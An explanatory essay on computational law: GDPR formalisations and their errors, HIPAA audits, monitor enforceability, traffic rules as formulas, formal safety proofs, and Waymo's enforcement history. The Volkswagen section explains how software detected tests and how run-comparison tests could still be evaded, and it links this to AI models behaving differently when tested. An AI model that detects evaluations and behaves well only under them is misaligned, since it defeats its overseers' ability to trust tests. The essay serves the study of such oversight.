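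Article 5 requires controllers to process data lawfully, and Article 6 lists the conditions that make processing lawful. One of them is that the person "has given consent" for one or more specific purposes. DAPRECO represents this as a constitutive norm, given here without its exceptions:

| Part of the formula | Plain meaning |
|---|---|
| `RexistAtTime a1 t1`, `and' a1 ep ehc eau edp` | The processing, consent, authorisation and nomination below all exist at time t1 |
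| `DataSubject w`, `PersonalData z w` | z is personal data about the person w |
| `Controller y z`, `Processor x`, `nominates' edp y x` | y controls the data and nominates x to process them |
| `PersonalDataProcessing' ep x z` | x processes the data |
| `Purpose epu`, `isBasedOn ep epu` | The processing is based on a purpose |
| `Consent c`, `GiveConsent' ehc w c` | The person gives consent |
| `AuthorizedBy' eau epu c` | The consent authorises the purpose |
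| Conclusion: `lawfulness ep` | The processing is lawful |

Robaldo and colleagues handle exceptions with negation as failure, which treats a statement as false if the program cannot derive it. Consent makes processing lawful unless the program can derive an exception, such as the user being under 16 (member states may lower the age to 13). This keeps the rules short, but companies benefit when data is missing. If a website never asks for users' ages, the program can't derive that a ten-year-old is under 16, so it treats the child's consent as valid.

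DAPRECO can also record disputed interpretations. Its default assumption is that unauthorised access to personal data counts as a data breach, and a programmer can add a court ruling that changes this. Robaldo and colleagues illustrate this with three invented judgments, in which an Italian court accepts the assumption, a Spanish court rejects it, and a French court makes an exception for security tests. The programmer marks the three as mutually exclusive.

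Translating a legal rule into a formula does not make its vague terms precise. Article 17(2) requires a controller that has published personal data and must erase them to take "reasonable steps" to inform others who hold copies. The formula includes a condition called `reasonable`, and somebody has to decide whether it is true. Similarly, the single condition `clearness` stands for the whole requirement that controllers inform people in clear and plain language.

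Robaldo and colleagues designed DAPRECO for compliance checking but left the checking for future work. In a thesis at the Technical University of Munich, Frank converted DAPRECO into SHACL, a language for testing whether data meet given conditions. Supervisory authorities could then compare the rules with a company's machine-readable description of its privacy practices. This would be faster than reading privacy policies, but it would find only the breaches that the company's own description reveals.

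### An error that legal experts missed

The best-documented check involving DAPRECO examined its own formulas. In *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification*, Hublet, Kvamme and Krstić (2024) converted all 966 formulas into a form of metric temporal logic that can also refer to individual people and pieces of data. They then examined the rules for seven GDPR articles and found many problems, including unclear conditions and mistakes about time.

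Their main example is Article 7(1), which requires a controller that relies on consent to be able to demonstrate that the person consented. In DAPRECO's version, which legal experts had already reviewed, this duty arises only if the person consents at the moment of processing. If Alice consents on Monday and a shop uses her address on Tuesday, the shop does not have to be able to prove her consent under this version. Hublet and colleagues corrected this with the operator ONCE, which means "now or at some earlier time". The formula for Article 6 in the table has the same structure, so on the same reading Monday's consent would not make Tuesday's processing lawful either.

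The formula may be correct if `GiveConsent` describes a lasting state rather than a single act. But Hublet and colleagues found no documentation of what the conditions meant and had to work it out from how the formulas used them. They think the experts missed the error partly because of this lack of documentation and partly because the logic's treatment of time was too complicated even for experts to use properly.

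The corrected rule seems to contain a new mistake. It requires the person to have consented to x, but x is the processor, not the controller. Customers who let a shop use their data have often never heard of the cloud company that stores the data. Under the new formula, the shop would then have no duty to be able to demonstrate their consent. No lawyers took part in this study, and Hublet and colleagues conclude that lawyers and programmers need to assess such rules together.

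### Auditing hospital disclosures with an incomplete log

American researchers had earlier worked on a similar problem with HIPAA, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act, whose privacy rule restricts when hospitals, insurers and others may disclose health information. *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* (Garg, Jia and Datta, 2011) built on a formalisation of all 84 clauses about sending such information. Many of these clauses include conditions that no one could check from a log. For example, a hospital may tell the police about a patient's death if it believes the death was suspicious.

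Garg and colleagues therefore designed an audit algorithm that treats each condition as true, false or unknown. Given a log L and a policy φ, it settles what it can and returns a shorter policy φ′ containing the rest:

reduce(L, φ) = φ′

A human can then answer the remaining questions, or the auditor can run the algorithm again when the log has more entries. Garg and colleagues proved that the algorithm always finishes, that φ′ gives the same verdict as φ on any later version of the log, and that φ′ contains no condition that the log already settles.

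One of their examples is a policy that allows a hospital to send a patient's health information only if the recipient is the patient's doctor and the purpose is treatment, or if the patient has consented beforehand. Suppose the log shows that a hospital sent Alice's list of medications to Bob in a message labelled "surgery":

| What else the log shows | Result |
|---|---|
| Alice consented to this disclosure beforehand | Lawful |
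| Bob is Alice's doctor, and she did not consent | A human decides whether surgery is a form of treatment |
| Bob is not her doctor, and she did not consent | Violation |
| Bob is not her doctor, and consent forms may be missing from the log | A human finds out whether she consented |

Garg and colleagues assume that a program cannot work out which purposes fall under which, so their algorithm leaves a human to decide even whether surgery is treatment. Leaving questions open is more useful in the last row, where the algorithm does not treat a missing form as proof that Alice never consented. It would also have left the child's age for a human to supply in the case where DAPRECO accepts a ten-year-old's consent.

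The 84 clauses contain 881 conditions, and a program could check 303 of them (34%) from a log. Garg and colleagues estimate that it could check another 402 if hospitals made modest changes, such as standardising message formats. This would raise the share to 80% and leave 176 conditions to humans. The same estimate gives these figures for whole clauses:

| Share of a clause's conditions that a program could check | Number of clauses |
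|---|---|
| All | 17 |
| At least 80%, but not all | 24 |
| At least 50%, but less than 80% | 29 |
| Some, but less than 50% | 8 |
| None | 6 |

So even after these changes, only about one clause in five would never need a human. The figures are a poor guide to how much work an auditor would save, because some clauses apply far more often than others and Garg and colleagues had no data from real hospitals. They also had not yet implemented the algorithm. The estimate of 80% may be too high as well, since a standard format makes labels readable but doesn't ensure that they are accurate. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that the sender's tags may not match the content of a message.

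The log can be sensitive, since it shows who received information about which patient. *Equivalence-based Security for Querying Encrypted Databases* (2015) presents an algorithm for auditing encrypted logs. These audits took slightly to moderately longer than audits of unencrypted logs.

### Which rules a monitor can enforce

Despite the title of Garg and colleagues' paper, their algorithm mainly verifies compliance after the fact. A monitor that could intervene while a program runs would do more. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out in 2000 which rules a monitor can enforce if all it can do is watch a program and halt it before a breach. Such a rule has to meet three conditions:

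- The monitor can judge each run of the program by itself, without comparing it to other possible runs.
- Nothing the program does later can repair a breach.
- Every breach shows after a finite number of steps.

Rules that meet these conditions are called safety properties, which require that some definite bad thing never happens. Schneider's example forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a certain file. The monitor needs only two states, "file not read" and "file read", and halts the program if it tries to send anything in the second state. The driving cap for lorries is also a safety property, since no later rest can undo a breach.

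A rule that a program must not leak a secret fails the first condition. Whether an output reveals the secret depends on what the program would have produced if the secret had been different, and a single run does not show that. A monitor can enforce a stricter rule, such as a ban on all messages after the program reads the secret, but it will also block harmless messages.

A rule that every user must eventually get access to a service isn't a safety property either, because however long a user has waited, access may still come. Adding a maximum waiting time makes it one, since a breach can then be detected at a definite moment. But a monitor that can only halt the program still can't enforce the rule, because halting doesn't give the user access or stop the deadline from passing.

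Schneider recognised that some safety properties are unenforceable. Basin et al. (2012) specified which ones more exactly by distinguishing the actions a monitor can control from those it can only observe, and gave necessary and sufficient conditions for a rule to be enforceable under this distinction. For example, a monitor can observe the passage of time but cannot prevent it. Other researchers have proved that monitors able to insert their own actions can enforce some rules that are not safety properties. Enforcing data protection law requires monitors of this kind, because many of its duties require a company to act, not just to refrain from acting.

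### Enforcing the GDPR in web applications

Hublet, Basin and Krstić, in *Enforcing the GDPR*, applied this theory to web applications. They divided the relevant events by what the monitor can do about them:

| Monitor's power | Events |
|---|---|
| Observe only | A user gives or withdraws consent, requests erasure or objects; the application collects or shares data, or claims a legal ground for using them |
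| Block | The application uses data for some purpose |
| Cause | The application erases or corrects data, gives the user access to them, or tells another company about an erasure |

The system attaches a unique tag to everything a user enters. The tag follows the data through each calculation, so if an application uses Alice's birthday to calculate her age group, the age group carries the birthday's tag. When the application tries to output something, the monitor checks the tags and blocks the output if it would break a rule. The monitor acts as a gate, like those researchers now place in front of AI agents. Hublet, Basin and Krstić (2024) describe the tracking method in more detail and prove it correct in *User-Controlled Privacy*.

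An application may use data for a purpose if the user has consented to that purpose and has not withdrawn consent, or if the application has claimed another legal ground. An earlier formalisation of this rule, by Basin and two other researchers, let one user's consent justify using another user's data. It also let a company override an objection by claiming the same legal ground again. Hublet and colleagues corrected both errors, but in their formula a claim of a legal ground specifies the data and not the purpose. If a shop claims that it needs Alice's address to deliver a parcel, the formula also lets it use the address for advertising until she objects.

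The group tested the system on three small applications: a microblog, a conference manager and a health record manager. Code written specifically for privacy made up less than 10% of each. On a laptop, ordinary requests took less than 75 milliseconds, which was up to ten times as long as without the monitor but still hardly noticeable to users. The applications spent most of that time waiting for the monitor's decision. Pages that listed every paper or patient took longer, but also no more than about ten times as long as without the monitor. The approach is therefore practical for small applications, but a large company's systems would be a much harder test.

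As of May 2023, 66% of the violations in a public database of GDPR fines involved articles that the system at least partly covers. Hublet and colleagues rightly treat this as a rough upper limit on the share it could have prevented, because a monitor that covers an article might not have prevented every breach of it. The system does not cover security (22% of cases), data minimisation (10%) or storage limitation (9%).

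Later work made it easier to tell in advance whether a monitor could enforce a rule. WhyEnf, the tool that Hublet and colleagues used in their 2024 study, tries to establish that a monitor can always keep a system compliant. It can also identify rules that a monitor can enforce "transparently", intervening only when the system would otherwise break them. The corrected version of Article 7(1) passed this test, on the assumption that the monitor can block processing. The tool could not detect that the rule requires consent to be given to the wrong party, because a monitor can enforce a mistaken rule as easily as a correct one.

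### An erasure request

Suppose Alice asks an online shop on 1 March to delete her address, and the GDPR entitles her to this. The shop has to comply "without undue delay" and within one month at the latest. Hublet and colleagues offer several versions of this rule, including one that allows 30 days. In slightly simplified notation, with G for "always" and S for "since", it reads:

G ¬∃p,u (¬Erase(u) S[≥30 days] EraseRequest(p, u))

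If a person p asked the application at least 30 days ago to erase the data u, the application must have erased u since then.

A monitor that only observes can record Alice's request and report a breach on 31 March if the shop has not deleted the address. On 20 March it cannot report a breach, even if the delay is already "undue", because the formula contains only the final deadline. Hublet and colleagues also give a stricter version that requires immediate deletion, which they suggest may be closer to the spirit of the law.

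The monitor cannot get Alice's address deleted by blocking actions. It could stop the shop from using the address, but the address would stay in the database. Halting the whole program on 30 March would be worse, because a halted program cannot delete anything.

To enforce the rule, the monitor has to cause the deletion. It calls a function that finds every table, row and field with the address's tag and deletes the contents or replaces them with a default value. The application can then repair anything that depended on the address, and the system logs the erasure. The monitor also has to act on time even if nobody is using the shop that night. The model in the 2024 study allows this because its monitor can issue commands without waiting for an event.

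The system can delete only the copies it controls. If an employee has exported the customer list to a spreadsheet on a private laptop, the monitor can't find that copy. If the shop has passed the address to a courier, the monitor can cause the shop to notify the courier, but the courier has to delete its own copy. The log would record that the shop had erased the address even if both copies still existed, so an auditor who checked the log against the formula would find no breach.

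Using 30 days can also give the wrong deadline. If "one month" means a calendar month, a request made on 1 February 2026 is due by 1 March, but the formula sets the deadline at 3 March. Monat and colleagues use date analysis to look for this kind of ambiguity in benefit rules.

Letting a monitor delete data carries a further risk. The formula requires deletion whenever the person who supplied the data requests it, but the GDPR makes exceptions, for example when another law requires the controller to keep the data. A hospital that used this formula in its health record system could destroy records it was legally required to keep. If a monitor wrongly blocks an action, someone can usually allow it later, but a wrongful deletion may be permanent. It would therefore make sense for a human to approve deletions where such an exception might apply.

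### Facts that enter by assertion

The monitor has to rely on what somebody enters about purpose, necessity and valid consent because, unlike a deletion, these are not events in a computer.

In Hublet and colleagues' system, the application's developers label each output with its purpose, which can be service, analytics or marketing. If they label an advertisement "service", the monitor will let it through to customers who agreed only to service messages. The system also records that the application has claimed a legal ground, but Hublet and colleagues accept that no program can check whether the claim is valid.

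An auditor can sometimes infer a purpose from behaviour. *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (2011) proposes a method that compares a physician's logged actions with everything that someone planning only for treatment might do. If the actions fit no such plan, the physician used the information for another purpose and broke the policy. The auditor still cannot be sure that the physician obeyed the policy if the actions do fit, because a physician who opens a neighbour's file out of curiosity may leave the same log entries as one who is treating the neighbour.

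Necessity is even harder to check. The principle of data minimisation allows controllers to process only the data they need for their purpose. Hublet and colleagues call this principle inherently unmonitorable. A shop needs customers' dates of birth only if it could not provide the same service without them, and a log of the shop's actions does not show whether it could. A regulator can ask the shop to justify collecting the dates, but would then have to judge the shop's answer.

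A monitor can record that Alice clicked "I agree", but the GDPR also requires consent to be informed and freely given. Some defects in consent are visible in the form. *Breaking the illusion* (2025) describes a system that detects consent violations by encoding the properties of consent forms as facts and the GDPR's requirements as rules. This is a good use of computational law because anyone can inspect a form. But even a flawless form does not show whether an employee agreed only for fear of annoying the boss.

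Recording these assertions is still worthwhile. If a shop labels an advertisement "service", the log contains a dated statement that a regulator can compare with the advertisement. Alice can also look up how the shop has used her data and object to that use. Both remedies depend on someone checking the label against the facts, and on a penalty for false labels.

Hublet and colleagues doubt that penalties can achieve compliance on a large scale, because violations remained ubiquitous even though authorities imposed nearly €3 billion in GDPR fines between July 2018 and May 2023. Help Net Security's *GDPR works, but only where someone enforces it* reports a slightly more hopeful study of web tracking, in which researchers visited the same popular websites from ten locations around the world. On 525 of these sites, visitors from the EU encountered about half as many connections to trackers as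 visitors from elsewhere. Most of the reduction occurred in the two jurisdictions where regulators bring cases. This suggests that legal enforcement matters, although a comparison between countries cannot prove that the cases caused the difference. A monitor is unlikely to replace legal enforcement, because a company willing to mislabel its advertising can also choose not to install a monitor. The GDPR requires controllers to take appropriate technical measures, but it does not prescribe a monitor of this kind.

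## Self-driving cars, traffic law and tests that machines can pass without complying

A driverless car measures many of the facts that traffic law depends on. Its sensors record its speed, its lane and the gap to the car ahead many times a second, so nobody has to enter them by hand, whereas developers have to label the purpose of an advertisement themselves. Many traffic rules also concern distances, speeds and the order of events, which temporal logic can express.

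### Motorway rules as formulas

Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues (2020), in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, wrote the main rules for German motorways as formulas. They took legal advice and used court decisions as well as the regulations, which often leave out details that a formula needs. Their rules require a driver to:

- keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead
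- avoid braking hard without a reason
- obey the speed limit, but not drive so slowly as to hold up traffic
- never stop, reverse or turn around
- not drive faster than the traffic to the left, with exceptions such as congestion
- leave a corridor for emergency vehicles in a traffic jam
- make room for vehicles joining the motorway

In 2022 Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff did the same for intersections. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020) expressed the rules for dual carriageways in plain linear temporal logic. All of these researchers tested their formulas on recorded traffic.

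A traffic trace contains much more information than a tachograph's record. It gives the position and speed of every vehicle at each moment, and a program uses these to work out whether, for example, one car is ahead of another in the same lane. This step already involves legal decisions, such as whether a car changing lanes enters the new lane when its first wheel crosses the line or when its last one does.

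Researchers can also use recordings to count how often human drivers break a formalised rule. A high count may mean that the drivers are careless or that the formula is stricter than the law. It can be hard to tell which, as with the rule on safe distance.

### How far is a safe distance?

German law says that the gap to the vehicle ahead must, as a rule, be large enough for a driver to stop behind it even if it brakes suddenly. If the follower drives at speed v_f and the leader at v_l, the smallest such gap is

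d = v_f · t + v_f² / (2a_f) − v_l² / (2a_l)

where t is the follower's reaction time and a_f and a_l are the rates at which the two vehicles can brake. (If the follower brakes harder than the leader, the cars can come closest before they stop, and the formula needs an extra case.) Suppose the follower drives at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) and the leader at 25. The follower reacts within one second, and both can brake at 8 m/s²:

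| Step | Distance |
|---|---|
| Follower's travel before braking: 30 × 1 | 30.0 m |
| Follower's braking distance: 30² / 16 | 56.3 m |
| Leader's braking distance: 25² / 16 | 39.1 m |
| Gap needed: 30.0 + 56.3 − 39.1 | about 47 m |

A follower 40 metres behind therefore breaks the rule. If both cars drove at 25 metres per second, their braking distances would cancel out, and the gap would only have to cover the 25 metres the follower travels during its reaction time.

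The statute doesn't specify the one second or the 8 m/s², or explain when "as a rule" stops applying. Germany's heavier fines for tailgating at more than 80 km/h start when the gap in metres is less than a quarter of the speedometer reading, which at 108 km/h is 27 metres. A driver 40 metres behind at that speed violates the formula but is well outside the range for those fines, so a count of such drivers in a recording would be poor evidence of how many a court would punish.

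The formula also needs an exception for a car that has just cut in. Suppose a car travelling at 25 metres per second moves into the lane 35 metres ahead of our follower. The gap is suddenly 12 metres too short, through no fault of the follower. The exception gives the follower time to restore the gap. With a grace period of three seconds, and the operator ONCE from the data protection rules, it reads

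G((leader ahead ∧ ¬ONCE[≤3 s] cut-in) → gap ≥ d)

If the follower brakes gently, at 2.5 m/s², it reaches the leader's speed after two seconds. By then the gap has shrunk to 30 metres, but the required gap is now only 25 metres, so the follower complies with a second to spare. If the follower does nothing, the gap shrinks to 20 metres after three seconds, and a monitor will report a breach.

Under this exception, however, the follower can hit another car without breaking the rule on safe distance. If the other car cuts in only 14 metres ahead and the follower does nothing, they collide after 2.8 seconds. A drafter could close this loophole by requiring the follower to start increasing the distance immediately, but would then have to decide how hard the follower must brake. In human traffic, a general duty of care covers such cases.

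### "Hazard" and "due care"

General duties are much harder to formalise. The German provision on safe distance also forbids the driver in front from braking hard without a compelling reason. A formula can define hard braking and list a slow car ahead as a compelling reason. The list would also have to include a child, a deer or a mattress in the road, but presumably not a plastic bag, and no drafter can complete it.

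The word "hazard" is also hard to formalize because it refers to what might happen. A ball rolling across the street can't hurt anyone in a car, but it is a hazard because a child may run after it. The trace shows the ball but no child. To write the rule as a formula, someone would have to decide how high the chance of a child running out must be before the driver has to slow down, and legislatures don't set such probabilities.

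Checking for "due care" requires a comparison with what a careful driver would have done, which the trace doesn't record either. California forbids driving faster than is "reasonable or prudent" given the weather, visibility, traffic and road surface, even below the posted limit. *A Path Towards Legal Autonomy* (Constant, Westermann and colleagues, 2024) proposes loading legal rules into a car's software, but cites the legal scholar Henry Prakken on the trouble logic-based systems have with words like "reasonable". Its own example uses a section of the California Vehicle Code on when an autonomous car may operate. The rule is used to decide whether the car should start its engine, which is easier than deciding how it should then drive in fog.

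California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has found a sensible way around part of the problem. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), companies testing autonomous cars must report every case of braking that:

- exceeds 5 m/s² for at least half a second
- takes at least 3 metres per second off the car's speed
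- happens on a road with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or more

The report must include the type of object that seems to have triggered the braking. A program can pick out these braking events without knowing whether the car had a good reason to brake, and an official can then judge that.

### Watching a car, steering it and proving it safe

People can use the same formula in three ways, which differ in what the manufacturer has to provide. A monitor outside the car requires nothing from the manufacturer. It uses only a record of the vehicles' positions and speeds, but whoever runs it has to guess how hard each car could have braked.

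The planner, the part of a driverless car's software that chooses its path, can also use the formula to discard any path on which the gap would become too short. *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) takes a related approach, training a program by rewarding good behaviour. This can make breaches rarer but doesn't rule them out. A planner has to apply the rule to the future, so it depends on a prediction of what other drivers will do. It also sometimes has to break one rule to obey another, for instance by crossing a solid line to get around a broken-down lorry, so its designers have to rank the rules.

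The most ambitious use is to prove that a car will always comply. *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) sets out a plan to do this by turning each traffic rule into a timed automaton, a finite automaton with clocks. The researchers hope to find conflicting rules by running several of these automata together, and they want to show that an autonomous car can follow the whole code. Rice's theorem rules out only a checker that works for every program, so it does not prevent this.

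### What a proof about the physical world covers

Some AI researchers want proofs of this kind for AI systems in general. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a framework with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification in that model. Proponents argue that a capable system might behave well in every test and badly later, whereas a proof covers every situation in the model. People could also check the proof without trusting the person or program that produced it.

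The safe-distance rule is a small example. The world model consists of the laws of motion, the one-second reaction time and the braking rates, and the specification is that the cars don't collide. The calculation above then proves that a gap of 47.2 metres is enough.

Andrew Dickson objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that such a proof applies to the model, not the world. He expected researchers to get, at best, guarantees about rough approximations that hold for short periods when AI systems act in the physical world. Researchers would also need more precise data about the starting conditions than anyone is likely to have.

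In our example, suppose worn tyres on a wet road limit the follower's braking to 5 m/s², while the leader can still brake at 8 m/s². The follower now needs a gap of 81 metres. With a gap of 47.2 metres, it would hit the stationary leader at about 66 km/h, even though the proof is correct.

The software can also differ from the model. In October 2021, a Pony.ai test vehicle hit a road divider and a traffic sign in California. According to the California State Assembly, a diagnostic function could mistake a harmless rounding difference for an error in the car's location. The driving system shut itself down, and the car crashed within 2.5 seconds. A proof that treated positions as exact real numbers could not have revealed this failure, because it would have contained no rounding differences.

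Nora Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, replied to Dickson and other critics in 2025. She accepted that guarantees are relative to a model, but argued that they can be probabilistic and that a model can allow for what its makers don't know. Car engineers already do something similar with Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a model Mobileye published in 2017, which calculates safe gaps from worst-case assumptions. If we assume the follower can brake at no less than 5 m/s² and the leader at no more than 10, the safe gap in our example grows to 89 metres. This covers the worn tyres, but in busy traffic other drivers would keep moving into the gap, and the car would have to fall back each time.

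So the dispute is partly about how much effort proofs take. AI systems can now find long machine-checked proofs, as they did for the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so proofs are easier to produce than they were in 2024. This doesn't answer Dickson's objection, because a better prover can't measure physical conditions such as tyre wear. Proofs look worthwhile for narrow physical questions, such as braking distances, where engineers can list and measure the assumptions. Nobody has a comparable model of how pedestrians behave, let alone of everything a general-purpose AI system might affect.

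### Volkswagen and the test that a car could recognise

Testing a machine is the obvious alternative when nobody can prove that it complies, but a machine can pass by detecting the test and complying only while it lasts. In 2015 the American authorities revealed that Volkswagen had programmed its diesel cars to do this. Regulators measured emissions in a laboratory, on a fixed schedule of speeds. The software detected tests from signals such as the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves in a laboratory, and then cleaned the exhaust properly. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides.

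*Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023) blames reliance on a single, precisely defined test, which made cheating trivial to program. The term "software doping" covers programs that a manufacturer deliberately designs to work against the interests of their users or of society. *Doping Tests for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) points out that this differs from an ordinary bug, so the usual methods for finding bugs don't catch it. The manufacturer also normally tests the software, as *Is your software on dope?* (2017) notes, and a cheating manufacturer won't report what it finds.

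No single run of the program shows the cheating. The laboratory run is clean, and a dirty run on the road might have an innocent cause, such as a steep hill. *Facets of Software Doping* (2018) therefore defines a clean program by comparing runs. Let i be a standard input, such as the official test schedule, i′ another input and P(i) the program's output for i. The program is clean if, for every such pair,

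distance(i, i′) ≤ κ₁ → distance(P(i), P(i′)) ≤ κ₂

A small change to the test must not change the result by much. The two limits, κ₁ and κ₂, are part of a contract that the manufacturer must accept in advance.

Suppose a car emits 60 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre in the official test. The contract allows emissions to change by at most 40 milligrams if the tester stays within 10 km/h of the official speeds. The tester repeats the test 5 km/h faster and measures 500 milligrams. The car fails because the two results differ by more than 40 milligrams, even if no law limits emissions at the higher speed. The monitors that Schneider described cannot enforce this rule because they evaluate each run separately.

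Comparing runs makes cheating harder but not impossible. A manufacturer that knows the limits could program the car to cheat only when its speed is more than 10 km/h away from the schedule. If the regulator widens κ₁ to prevent this, it also has to widen κ₂, because even cars that are not programmed to cheat emit more when driven much faster. Real tests are also awkward because no driver can follow a speed schedule exactly. *Doping Tests for Cyber-Physical Systems* calls such tests very hard to carry out and offers ways to make them feasible.

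A comparison of this kind eventually exposed Volkswagen. Researchers at West Virginia University drove diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment and found far higher emissions than in the laboratory. The European Union has required road tests for new car models since 2017. Regulators of other machines, including AI models whose behavior differs from their own descriptions of it, can likewise learn more from a test that the machine cannot detect.

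### A ticket without a driver

Police officers on ordinary streets carry out tests that no manufacturer can prepare for, but they need someone to hold responsible. In September 2025, officers in San Bruno, California, saw a driverless taxi from Waymo, a sister company of Google, make an illegal U-turn. They stopped the car and found nobody to ticket (Carrier Management, 2025). They wrote that their citation books "don't have a box for 'robot'", and called Waymo to report a glitch.

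Since 1 July 2026, a California police officer who sees an autonomous vehicle break a traffic law can issue a notice of noncompliance to its manufacturer, although the notice doesn't carry a fine. The California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) describes the procedure. The officer leaves the notice in the car with the registration papers, hands it to a company representative or sends it to the company. The manufacturer must pass it on to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer thought the car's behaviour put people at risk. A manufacturer that fails to do so can lose its permit.

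A notice has little direct effect. Under the statute, as published in FindLaw's *California Code, Vehicle Code* (2025), it creates no presumption that the vehicle is unsafe, and the manufacturer may contest it. The California State Assembly found no specified penalty and thought it unclear what, if anything, the DMV would do on receiving a notice. A human driver, by contrast, pays a fine and can eventually lose their licence. Jalopnik's *Police Can't Ticket Driverless Waymo For Illegal U-Turn* reports that the Teamsters, a union that represents many drivers, complain of unequal enforcement. Arizona and Texas have changed their laws so that police can cite robotaxis.

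Addressing the notice to the manufacturer makes sense. A DMV spokesperson quoted in *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles* explains that the manufacturer is responsible for correcting the behaviour, and a software correction can reach every car in the fleet. It is stranger that police do not have to send the DMV a copy, because the department then relies on the company to report its own breaches. If a company withheld a notice, the DMV might never know that it had a reason to revoke the permit.

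California has already had trouble relying on a company's own account. In October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The car stopped, then moved again and dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. The DMV withdrew Cruise's permit after claims that the company had paused the video of the crash before the dragging began. Cruise never got its permit to drive without a human back, and General Motors later closed the robotaxi service.

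The most promising part of the new rules is the data that the DMV can request after a notice. These include video, the car's speed, acceleration, braking and steering commands, and plots of its distance from anything in its path and their relative speed. Those are the main inputs to the safe-distance formula, so an official could use a computer to check a tailgating notice. The manufacturer supplies these data too, so the official would want an independent recording to compare them with.

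Fines alone may not change much. Parking tickets go to a vehicle's owner, so Waymo has always had to pay them. *Waymo Slapped With About 8,300 Traffic tickets in 18 Months* (Herger, 2026) reports that Waymo received 4,178 tickets in San Francisco in 2025 and another 4,131 by 17 July 2026. The company paid $957,008, or about $115 a ticket. It kept parking illegally despite the fines, and the monthly average rose by more than 80%, though this may partly reflect a larger fleet.

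### Waymo and the school buses

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm, and to stay stopped until it has finished. In simplified form:

G((stopped ∧ signals on) → X(stopped ∨ signals off))

Few traffic rules are clearer than this one, but Waymo's cars repeatedly broke it. The company explained why in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. The cars had a feature that kept them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. After Waymo changed how its software predicted the behaviour of other road users, the software could classify a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car would then drive on past the extended stop arm.

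The feature had not caused this problem before, and the update did not change any rule about school buses. A proof or test of the old version would not have revealed the problem in the updated one. The duties to keep out of the way and to stay stopped for a bus also conflicted, as Fluffy's duties to chase a burglar and to stay near the house did. Waymo's remedy was to rank the two duties, so the revised software no longer puts keeping out of the way above staying stopped.

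Waymo noticed the first case on 22 September 2025 and installed a fix in all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 citations for the behaviour and no collisions. By the time of the formal recall in December, the school district in Austin had documented 19 incidents. In one, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street. The district had also asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road when children were travelling to and from school, and NHTSA wrote to Waymo to ask whether it had complied.

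The violations continued after the remedy. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, describes a case in Austin on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car with nobody inside was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. Its software sent a question to a remote assistant in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car then drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out.

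Software that followed the formula perfectly would have done the same, because the formula allows a car to drive on once the signals are off, and the assistant had said they were off. Waymo's record would have shown no breach if it contained only that answer. Investigators know the answer was wrong because the bus had its own cameras. An auditor of Fluffy would need a second source of this kind.

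Five other vehicles also passed the bus during that stop, so human drivers break the rule too. Waymo's safety board considered how often people illegally pass school buses before it decided on the recall. That comparison is relevant to whether the cars make the roads safer, but it is no defence under a rule that every driver has to obey. Unlike one driver's impatience, a software fault can also cause the same violation in thousands of cars.

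On 9 November 2026 the federal regulator, NHTSA, opened a new inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents occurred after Waymo said it had finished installing the remedy. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026). This is encouraging, but citations count only the violations that somebody saw and pursued. NHTSA knew of one incident when it opened its first investigation in October 2025, and considered earlier ones likely because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

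### Off the freeways

Until April 2026, the California DMV could only suspend or revoke a company's permit, which are much stronger measures than a notice, and it rarely did either. It can now also limit the size of a fleet, restrict the hours and roads on which it operates, or require a human in the car.

On 11 November 2026, the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes two incidents in the San Francisco Bay Area. Three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on Highway 101, and another reportedly tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic. Waymo had already recalled its software that year because, according to NHTSA, a car could enter a closed construction zone on a freeway "and continue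 driving at speed". The DMV found that the problem kept recurring despite corrective measures.

The DMV had no difficulty applying the word "hazard" here, although it is hard to put into a formula. Officials looked at what the cars had done, made a judgement and took responsibility for it. They did not have to find the fault in the software, because Waymo needs a permit to operate and so has a strong incentive to find it.

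As of 17 November the ban was still in force, and Waymo had also restricted its freeway driving in other states. It may continue testing on California's freeways with a trained specialist in the car. To get the ban lifted, it has to show that its cars can handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions. Volkswagen's cars passed emissions tests by detecting when they were being tested, so the DMV would be wise to choose the construction zones itself and not announce them in advance.

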